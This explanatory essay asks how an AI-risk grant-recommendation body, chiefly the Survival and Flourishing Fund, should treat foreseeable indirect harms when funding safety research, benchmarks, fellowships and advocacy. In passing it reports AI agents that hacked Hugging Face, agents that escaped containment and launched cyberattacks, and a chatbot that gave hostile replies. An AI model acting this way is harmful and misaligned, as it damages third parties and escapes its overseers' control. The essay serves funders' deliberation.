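# How a grant-recommendation body should decide which AI activities to support when harm is foreseeable

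## What does a grant-recommendation body do, and what counts as a foreseeable harm?

A grant-recommendation body evaluates grant applications and advises donors, here called funders, who make the final decision. It helps people who have a lot of money to give away but lack the time or expertise to judge many proposals themselves. The main such body in artificial intelligence (AI) is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, also advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

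Most of the AI work that SFF supports aims to reduce the dangers of AI. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's survey of the donors and organisations that work against the worst of those dangers, points to a tension among them, because some have tried to advance highly capable AI as part of their effort to make AI safe. A single project can also reduce the danger while adding to it through what other people do with its results. A body that recommended such a project did not commit the harm itself, but it may have been able to foresee it, and it needs a policy for such cases.

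### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises the submission and evaluation of applications so that donors can decide where to give. In its answers to applicants, it says that it is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, given through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI. He is also the primary client of SFF's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC).

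Advising and giving are not entirely separate at SFF. SFF keeps an account under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and lists that account as the source of its 2019 grants. It still describes one class of quick grants, discussed below, as grants "for SFF to make". Others hold the legal power to pay, but people chosen by SFF and its funders make most of the funding decisions.

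The Survival and Flourishing Fund's sums have grown fast. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for the last round of 2019, $9.6 million for the second half of 2021 and $19.86 million for the main round of 2024. In 2025 the total recommended was $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund originally estimated $14–28 million for the main round of 2026 but now expects $63.64 million to be distributed.

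Moskovitz's contributions probably explain most of the excess. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of a much larger grantmaker, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. SFF's call for 2026 applications named Tallinn as the only funder, but more than half the entries in the published results list both Tallinn and Moskovitz, with two amounts. If the amounts follow the order of the names, Moskovitz's total about $29 million.

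The Survival and Flourishing Fund may also recommend funding for companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and occasionally elsewhere under stricter terms. The money may be an investment or a "non-dilutive" grant, for which the funder takes no shares. The 2026 list includes Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and Ulyssean, which makes tools for AI security. Both are public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose alongside profit.

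### A test of AI agents

A hypothetical grant application can show how the money moves and where harm might arise. Suppose a small non-profit wants to build a public test of how well AI agents can do AI research. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, writing and running code without a person directing each step. The test would consist of a few dozen typical research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small model or finding the mistake that spoiled an experiment. The non-profit would pay human researchers to attempt the same tasks for comparison. It would then test each new AI model on them and publish the tasks, the scoring code and the scores.

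If agents can do the work of AI researchers, AI can help build its own successors, and it may then develop faster than governments and the public can respond. A rising score on the test would be a warning while they still had some time to act.

The test also gives developers a target. AI companies very much want their agents to be able to do AI research, and a public test with automatic scoring makes that easier to pursue. They can train their models on the tasks, or on similar ones, keep whichever version scores higher, and advertise the result. The realistic tasks and exact scoring that make the warning credible also make the test useful to developers. A vaguer test would help them less, but it would also be unconvincing as a warning.

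Some real grant recommendations resemble this example. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give $775,000 to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and pledge a further $1,426,000 if METR raises money from others. In the same round it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Evaluators who all want to reduce the danger can evidently disagree widely about how to do it.

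### Who decides what

The non-profit first fills in SFF's application form, deciding what to propose and how to describe it, including how much to say about how AI companies might use the test. A non-profit applicant must be a registered charity or have one as its sponsor, and a company applicant must already be incorporated.

The form goes to the Speculators, people with budgets for quick grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), there are about 40 of them, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. Any one of them can approve a grant alone, although SFF expects them to tell the others. A Speculation Grant is also the usual way into the main evaluation. SFF reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. So if a single Speculator likes the agent test, the non-profit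 may have money within weeks, before any panel has discussed what developers would do with the tasks.

SFF later adjusts each Speculator's budget according to how highly the evaluators in the next round rate the grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an institute, the evaluators like the choice, and her budget ends at $249,000. The adjustment rewards her for anticipating what other evaluators will think some months later. The good or harm the project did affects her budget only to the extent that those evaluators know of it.

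The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its main evaluators Recommenders. It planned for twelve in the 2026 Main Round, six with a general brief, three looking especially at whether AI will concentrate power, and three at whether it can help the disempowered. SFF and the funders draw up the list of candidate Recommenders together, and the membership changes from round to round. Recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar to each applicant would do, and SFF combines their estimates into recommended grants through a procedure called the S-Process. Tallinn's stated priorities guide the Recommenders but do not bind them. They must at least skim every application that has received a Speculation Grant, but SFF does not ask them to evaluate each one in full because their time is limited.

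The funder then decides. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts himself. He might also not carry out a recommendation because doing so was too difficult or time-consuming. The funder cannot as easily take back money that has already gone out through Speculators. In 2025 such grants exceeded the eventual recommendations by a total of $0.59 million. The Secure AI Project, for example, had already received $520,000 when the evaluators recommended $383,000.

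After the funder makes its decision, a paying entity handles the grant. For a charity, this is usually the charitable foundation that hosts a donor-advised fund, an account from which the foundation pays out on the donor's advice. For a company, it is SFC. The payer checks whether the recipient is eligible and the paperwork is in order, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants can take one to three months. Nothing suggests that the payer also reconsiders whether the agent test is a good idea.

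The grantee decides how to carry out the project, including which tasks to write, whom to hire and when to publish. By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release their results openly, free for anyone to use, with exceptions for things like tamper-detection hardware that openness might weaken. Under that default, the agent test would be published, and much of the harm depends on whether it is.

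People with no connection to the grant make the decisions in the outside world. Officials choose whether to act on a worrying score, and AI companies choose whether to train on the tasks. SFF might not hear of either decision, because it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, divides the work in the same way as SFF. It charges funders 5 per cent of the grants it arranges and passes 2 percentage points of that to the evaluators. Funders can read all the applications before they commit anything and can leave at any time. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the platform, earlier helped build the software SFF uses.

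### The terms

A few terms need fixing before anyone can say what a body should answer for.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* notes that people often use "existential catastrophe" to include a future in which a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity without killing it. An example would be an AI system that permanently took control of the world's governments but left everyone alive. The term does not cover a war that killed millions if civilisation recovered from it.

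The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. The effect of a grant is the difference between what happens and the counterfactual, and it is often much smaller than the funded project, or something different. Suppose a foundation pays for a new library roof that the town had already budgeted for. The library would have had the roof anyway, so the grant changed only what the town did with the money it saved.

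*Downside risk* is the chance that a grant leaves the world worse off than it would have been without the grant. It is easy to confuse with the chance that the grant fails. A charity that prints safety leaflets no one reads has wasted the funder's money but changed little else. But if a charity campaigns for a safety law so clumsily that legislators drop a bill they were about to pass, the world is worse off than if the charity had done nothing.

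An *indirect effect* is a consequence that comes about through the later choices of people other than the grantee. For example, a charity trains nurses in a poor district, and some of them use the qualification to find better-paid work abroad. The district's hospital loses staff it would otherwise have kept. The loss is indirect because it depends on the nurses' decisions to leave and foreign hospitals' decisions to hire them.

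A harm is *foreseeable* if a careful evaluator could have seen, at the time of the decision, that it might happen, even if it was unlikely. For example, anyone who funds a children's camp beside a river can foresee that a child might fall in, though at most such camps no child does.

An indirect consequence can still be foreseeable. Consequences are sometimes harder to predict when they depend on another person's choice, but other people's choices can be among the easiest things to predict, especially when one knows what they want. For example, an AI company's effort to raise its score on a prominent test of a valuable skill is an indirect consequence, but it is easier to predict than most of the non-profit's own timetable.

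### Foreseen, missed and unforeseeable

Suppose the non-profit publishes the agent test and harm results. How we can judge the body that recommended the grant depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was beforehand.

An evaluator may have foreseen the harm and written in her notes that developers would probably train on the tasks, but recommended the grant because she judged the warning to be worth more. She may have misjudged this, but she took a known risk for a reason that others can examine.

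Or it may have been foreseeable but the evaluators missed it. They liked the team, had dozens of other applications to get through, and never asked who else would want such a test. One conversation with an engineer at an AI company would have raised the point. This can happen without anyone being careless. When a body asks its evaluators to skim, as SFF does, they will miss some of what a careful reader would notice, and that results from how the body chose to use their time.

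Finally, the harm may have depended on something nobody could have known. Suppose one of the tasks uses a common piece of free software. Two years later, an agent attempting the task accidentally finds a security flaw in the software, the non-profit publishes a record of the attempt as it always does, and thieves read it. No evaluator could have identified the flaw beforehand, because no one had discovered it yet.

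Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. A careful evaluator could not have foreseen this specific harm, but could have said in general terms that published records of what capable agents do might contain something dangerous. A body that asks afterwards whether it could have known can therefore get nearly any answer it likes by choosing the description. Hindsight also distorts the answer, because a harm that has happened always looks easier to predict than it was. Evaluators can partly protect against both problems by recording at the time which kinds of harm they considered and how likely they thought them.

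### Four policies

For harms that it can foresee but would not itself commit, a body might adopt any of four policies.

1. It can stay out of AI, and recommend no project in the field, the agent test included.
2. It can ignore indirect effects, and judge the agent test by what the non-profit itself will do and not by what AI companies may do with the result.
3. It can fund on narrow criteria alone, and recommend the agent test if it meets a fixed list of conditions, with no further inquiry into its consequences.
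4. It can take responsibility for foreseeable consequences, including indirect ones, and count the likely use of the agent test by developers as part of what it is recommending.

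## How can money meant to make AI safer speed up dangerous AI?

The choice among these policies depends partly on how money for safety could do harm. The main worry is *acceleration*, which means developing more capable AI sooner and so leaving less time to prepare for it. A system's *capabilities* are what it can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Some funders already look out for acceleration. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, promises to screen out grants that are too likely to speed up AI progress considerably or to make dangerous AI look safe. Its evaluators score applications from −5 to +5, so they can mark a project as harmful rather than merely useless.

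At least six routes lead from a well-meant grant to more dangerous AI, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### Safety research that improves the product

Many defects make an AI system both unsafe and unpopular. A model that ignores its instructions or insults people worries safety researchers and drives away customers. When researchers fix such a defect, the company has a better product, so it sells more and attracts more investment. Rivals then hurry to catch up, and the industry reaches the next generation of models sooner.

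The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that two months after its release it had 100 million monthly users.

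By then people concerned about AI risk were asking whether the research had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to solve the basic problems of controlling AI before anyone could do much about the harder ones. He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expected that others would have developed it once it became commercially important. This argument relies on what philanthropists call *replaceability*, the extent to which another funder or worker would have done the same thing. Finally, he doubted that holding back would have gained much time, because investors would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed in when they saw their mistake.

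Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed in the comments under Christiano's post. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that the chatbot had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and prompting Google and Microsoft to race. He also rejected the idea that others had been about to do the same, because the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had largely built.

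Two OpenAI models provided something close to an experiment on the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the difference between the models was real but modest, though they may also have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had become notorious for its hostile replies. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that Habryka called "economically unviable".

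Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their tone suggests. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to believe that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total that size. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release. Habryka thought the added money would do several times more harm than ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building more general systems. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Both men admitted that all of these were guesses.

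Habryka recalled warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He also recalled Christiano replying that if this were so, people who wanted to sell AI would already be working on it. Any grant evaluator might reason the same way about an application. If Habryka was right about ChatGPT, that reasoning was wrong about RLHF, the case where it mattered most.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied, correctly, that doing something sooner or differently has effects of its own, and that one must weigh the bad effects against the good. But the commenter's argument still has some force, since an evaluator who discounts a project's harm because someone else would have done the work must also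 discount its benefit.

Since then the argument has widened from one technique to safety work in general. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, argued in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety efforts inside the leading companies were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. If so, companies will tend to adopt the safety research that helps them ship and neglect the rest, whatever the researchers intended. Christiano had asked researchers to show which important failure each RLHF project would help fix, and had never claimed that such work was automatically good. An evaluator could also ask whether customers would have made the company fix that failure anyway.

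### Tests that become targets

The agent test described earlier might speed up AI because developers could train their models on its tasks. Paying only for safety tests may not prevent this, because many of them turn out to measure capabilities.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to find how many. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score, based on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighting of the twelve tests along which the models differed most. For model i,

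capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ran the models on safety tests, adjusted every scale so that a higher number meant safer, and calculated each test's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which compares how the two rank the models. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They also calculated each safety test's correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. They counted any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

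| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
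| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% | −66.8% |

A developer could raise the first five scores just by training a bigger model. GPQA's creators hoped it would help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but AI companies later quoted their GPQA scores when they launched new models. More capable models did worse on the last two tests, so a company would have had to do something other than make its model more capable to improve those scores.

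These correlations show that, on many safety tests at the time of the study, working for a better score was nearly the same as working for a more capable model. They do not prove that any test has sped up AI. Ren and colleagues did not study what developers did after a test came out, and the models they compared date from 2024 or before, the strongest of them far behind those of 2026. A low correlation does not guarantee that a test is good either, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

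Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with capabilities. An evaluator could easily ask for that, but it would not help with the agent test, which is meant to measure a dangerous capability. A better defence of funding that test is that AI companies already employ plenty of people who can write realistic research tasks. The grant therefore speeds companies up only to the extent that the public test is more useful to them than the tests they would have made themselves. The tasks may add little, but the publicity may add more, because a company gains more by beating its rivals on a well-known test.

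### Training programmes and where their graduates go

A fellowship that trains people in AI safety research also teaches them general AI research skills. Graduates learn how models work, meet people at the leading companies, and become attractive to employers who pay far more than a charity can. Some take jobs making models more capable, and others join safety teams whose work helps companies sell those models.

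Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. In a 2023 survey of 329 people doing such work or likely to do it, 60% named a programme or organisation the team had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample was skewed, partly because some respondents came through those same organisations. But if the programmes do change careers as much as she thinks, they also have a large part in the careers that turn out badly.

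There seem to be few of those. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader, he estimated that about 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI but not on their safety teams. He used AI tools and his own judgement, with no formal definition of safety work, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS, the largest of the nine, also says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

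*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. If Clay's 4.5% held for all of them, around a hundred people from that year would end up at the leading companies in jobs outside safety. That count depends on which jobs are classed as safety work. In an early survey of MATS alumni, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three said they were working on capabilities, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

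Defenders of the programmes usually argue that they lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities work. This argument works if safety depends on the balance between the two groups. It is weaker if what matters is how much time is left before dangerous AI arrives, because the 500 new capabilities researchers shorten that time regardless of how many people join safety research.

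The effect also depends on what the graduates would have done otherwise. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had nearly taken a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Without the programmes and friends that drew him into AI safety, he would probably have gone into finance, which would have affected AI very little either way. Placement figures do not distinguish him from a machine-learning student who would have joined an AI company anyway.

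A job on a company's safety team may not count as a success. Clay left people with such jobs out of his 4.5%, but Bengio would probably have been less generous. In his letter of 8 October 2026, he called on people at the leading AI companies who put safety first to leave. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he passed no judgement on those who stay. But he argued that no company or country is ready to build very powerful AI safely, and that everyone who works on it should ask whether they want to be part of the effort. He was also recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany but, he wrote, lacked time and people.

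In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judged that the company probably did more good than harm, because an AI company can do things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing for danger or sharing credible evidence of it. This judgment was not decisive for him, since he thought a person can do good inside an institution that does harm. He joined even though he agreed with critics that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent.

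Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a gloomier account of the same company. He describes colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on. Benton went to METR, the non-profit tester that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, because he doubted that governments would restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was going on. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, no longer felt sure that the world was better off for the company's existence.

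So an evaluator has to take a side in this dispute before they can learn much from a fellowship's placement figures. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith would see thirty graduates on Anthropic's safety team as a reason to renew the grant, while someone who agrees with Bengio would see them as part of the harm the fellowship is responsible for. The departures suggest that safety staff often have less influence from the inside than they expected.

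### Work that companies would have paid for

Even safety work that gives developers no new powers can speed up dangerous AI, according to an argument published in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The argument has two parts, one about companies' budgets and one about public alarm.

AI companies have selfish reasons to pay for some safety work, because it protects their brands and keeps away lawsuits and regulation. According to the argument, they keep paying until another dollar spent on safety would bring in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for some of the safety work, the company can spend less on it.

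The reasoning is easy to put into symbols. Suppose a company has a budget K, spends s on safety and spends the rest on capabilities. Donors pay for further safety work worth g, which the company can use just as well as its own. The company gains B(s + g) from safety and C(K − s) from capabilities, and it does best where

B′(s + g) = C′(K − s)

that is, where the last dollar earns the same on either side. When donors raise g, the company changes its own safety spending by

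ds/dg = −B″ / (B″ + C″)

for each dollar they give. If extra spending on capabilities always earns about the same return, C″ is zero and the answer is −1. The company withdraws a dollar for every dollar donated, the total amount of safety work stays the same, and the donor has in effect paid for capabilities. If the return on capabilities falls as spending rises, the company withdraws less than a dollar and some of the donation survives as extra safety.

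Much depends on whether the company can use the donated work in place of its own. It probably can if donors pay researchers to train today's models not to take harmful actions, but it cannot if they pay for ways to verify an international AI treaty, which no company would have funded. The assumption that the company's budget is fixed is more doubtful. Leading AI companies can raise billions when they see a profitable use for the money, so they don't need a donor to free some up. The forum author also thinks the direct boost to capabilities is minor, because companies' safety budgets are small. The more likely loss is that the grant achieves nothing, though even that assumes the companies would have done the work as soon and as well. Christiano's reply about timing applies here too.

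The other half of the argument is that preventing AI incidents can reduce later efforts to make AI safer. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Incidents like that frighten companies, governments and the public into putting more effort into safety. That effort prevents further incidents, people relax, and the effort falls off again. Safety work funded by donors also prevents some incidents, and with them the extra effort, including regulation, that they would have prompted. Someone who believes that only strong regulation can prevent a catastrophe might conclude that such work is slightly harmful.

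Events in the autumn of 2026 support part of this argument by showing that AI incidents can cause alarm. On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, 400 scientists called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Alarm may not produce adequate rules, though, and Bengio wrote that same month that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time.

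Alarm can also have causes other than incidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, trace a surge of public attention in September to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. The earlier incidents may well have made people readier to listen to him, but a resignation harms nobody, and his seems to have had much of the effect that accidents are supposed to have in this argument.

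Some safety work creates warning signs, so the weakest assumption is that it mostly removes them. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings, and the agent test is also meant to give warning. Benton points out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and a fault has to be detected before it can alarm anyone.

Christiano answered an older version of the argument in 2023, when critics complained that RLHF covers up problems that people would otherwise have to solve properly. He thought the critics were far too optimistic that superficial faults would push people to make deep repairs. In his experience, people find another superficial repair instead. Holding back safety money in the hope of a useful accident also raises a moral problem, because the funder would be putting people at risk without their consent and could not be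 sure that the accident would be small. The argument gives funders a good reason to prefer work that companies would never pay for, but a much weaker reason to leave known faults alone.

### False reassurance

A grant can also speed up dangerous AI without changing any AI system, by paying for a test, a partnership or a respected researcher that makes a company look careful. Officials then feel less need to intervene, engineers with doubts feel better about joining, and the company meets less resistance. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund calls this "safety-washing", after the greenwashing of polluting products, and warns that it could lead to complacency.

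Ren and colleagues give a small but clear example. BBQ Disambiguated is a set of questions that accompanies a test of social bias. Its creators presented it as a check on whether models can answer when the facts are plain, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on it as a measure of safety. The creators' proper explanation of the test did not prevent this, so an evaluator should not be much reassured by a grantee's promise to describe its results carefully.

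The agent test could mislead people in the same way. If the agents score badly because of a fault in the scoring code, a company that wants to avoid regulation could quote the scores as evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research. The name of an independent charity would make this claim more convincing than if the company made it alone.

Like tests, the people who join an AI company can reassure others about its safety. Carlsmith worried that his move to Anthropic would suggest more approval of the company than he felt, and he published his reasons partly to prevent that. A year later, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed a statement attacking the gap between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. The center, where Ren and most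 of his colleagues worked, evidently believes that the branding reassures people, though the statement does not measure how many.

The surge of alarm in September 2026 makes it unlikely that the public as a whole has been falsely reassured. But false reassurance can still do harm if it reaches the official who has to decide whether a company's own tests are sufficient.

### Advocacy that backfires

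Some grants, such as PauseAI Global's, pay for campaigns to slow AI down. Like the clumsy safety charity mentioned earlier, such a campaign could sink a bill that was about to pass. It could also lead companies that had barely noticed a proposal to hire lobbyists against it, and those lobbyists could stay on to fight the next one.

The forum author who made the substitution argument expects AI companies to lobby more if donors spend more on advocacy, but still recommends the advocacy. The author argues that campaigners have the truth on their side, that the public distrusts technology companies, and that extra lobbying brings diminishing returns. That seems a little hopeful, because companies have far more money than campaigners and people with a good case often lose political fights. But companies facing regulation would lobby anyway, and a backlash counts against a grant only to the extent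 that the grant caused it.

Warnings about AI can also backfire, because someone who hears that AI will be enormously powerful, and disastrous in the wrong hands, may conclude that the right people must build it first. Bengio says that people in the United States reason this way when they argue that China must not get there first, and that each American company believes it alone would use the technology morally. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has similarly sped up the race by believing that only it would take the right precautions.

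Evidence for this last route is thin. It consists mostly of predictions and insiders' opinions about motives, and profit would give companies a reason to race even if nobody had warned them. In September 2026 alarm seemed to have the opposite effect, when company heads joined the calls for a slowdown, though Bengio did not think their conduct matched their words.

### Small sums and large effects

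The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute about $63.64 million through its main round of 2026. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 1,800 times as much. Even if every dollar of the round freed a dollar for capabilities, the effect on the industry would be very small.

If philanthropy can still speed up AI, it must be through things that cost little and spread widely. A research idea is the clearest example. A few people at OpenAI developed RLHF while the organisation was still small, and once they published it, any company could copy it for free. A good public test spreads in the same way. A fellowship costing a few tens of thousands of dollars may redirect a forty-year career, and occasionally a fellow goes on to found a company. A trusted charity's endorsement can be worth more to a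 developer than the charity's entire budget. These effects depend little on the size of the grant, so a body that scrutinised only the largest applications would miss many of them.

How much a safety researcher speeds up AI also depends on timing. When Christiano began his work in 2017, few people were training large language models, and one able researcher could make a noticeable difference. The same researcher would now be one among many thousands, so Christiano's argument that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress has become stronger. The argument is weakest for an idea that the whole industry lacks and would adopt at once.

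Anyone who defends a grant as too small to do harm also has to explain how it is large enough to do good. One reasonable explanation is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so one more person or useful idea makes a bigger proportional difference to safety. But this holds only if the results are more useful to people working on safety than to people working on capabilities, and it is far from clear that RLHF or a popular test of AI agents meets that condition.

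## What happened when funders backed projects that later raised alarm?

Critics still argue about the results of several AI projects that funders backed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI that came with a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. Philanthropists began funding Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in 2022, and in 2025 some of its staff left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. The OpenAI grant is older than SFF, but SFF's evaluators could face a similar choice in any round because they consider companies as well as charities.

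### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation responded by proposing a partnership and general support that OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations openly trying to build transformative AI, and thought a funder close to one of them could make safety research more respectable and help people build careers in it. It also thought that if transformative AI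 arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk.

The foundation did discuss one danger, that OpenAI's initial promise to distribute AI widely might prove a mistake if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it believed that OpenAI had moved closer to its own view. But in the main text of its explanation, the foundation did not consider whether the grant would bring dangerous AI sooner, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. It planned to review whether the partnership had changed anything, whether OpenAI was still a leader, and whether OpenAI's leadership still shared its views. At renewal it would ask whether OpenAI was a positive force, or was becoming a positive force with the foundation's help. That question was broad enough to cover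 acceleration but did not mention it, so a reviewer could have overlooked it.

The foundation disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it ranked OpenAI among the leaders, but did not say whether it had asked Amodei and Christiano.

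OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, and Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, gave up his board seat in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the four directors behind the decision. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner soon left the board. The episode suggests that directors have little power over a company whose staff and investors oppose them, but it is weak evidence about the grant, because the foundation's seat had ended two years earlier.

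Hoffman (2017) objected to the arrangement almost at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, which he took to be the approval of a respected AI safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Later critics were more concerned that OpenAI had sped up AI and added to the excitement about it. Karnofsky has since agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad.

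The fullest defence appears in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky reported that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter admitted that it is hard to show what difference any director makes, but saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or that its other donors would have given more.

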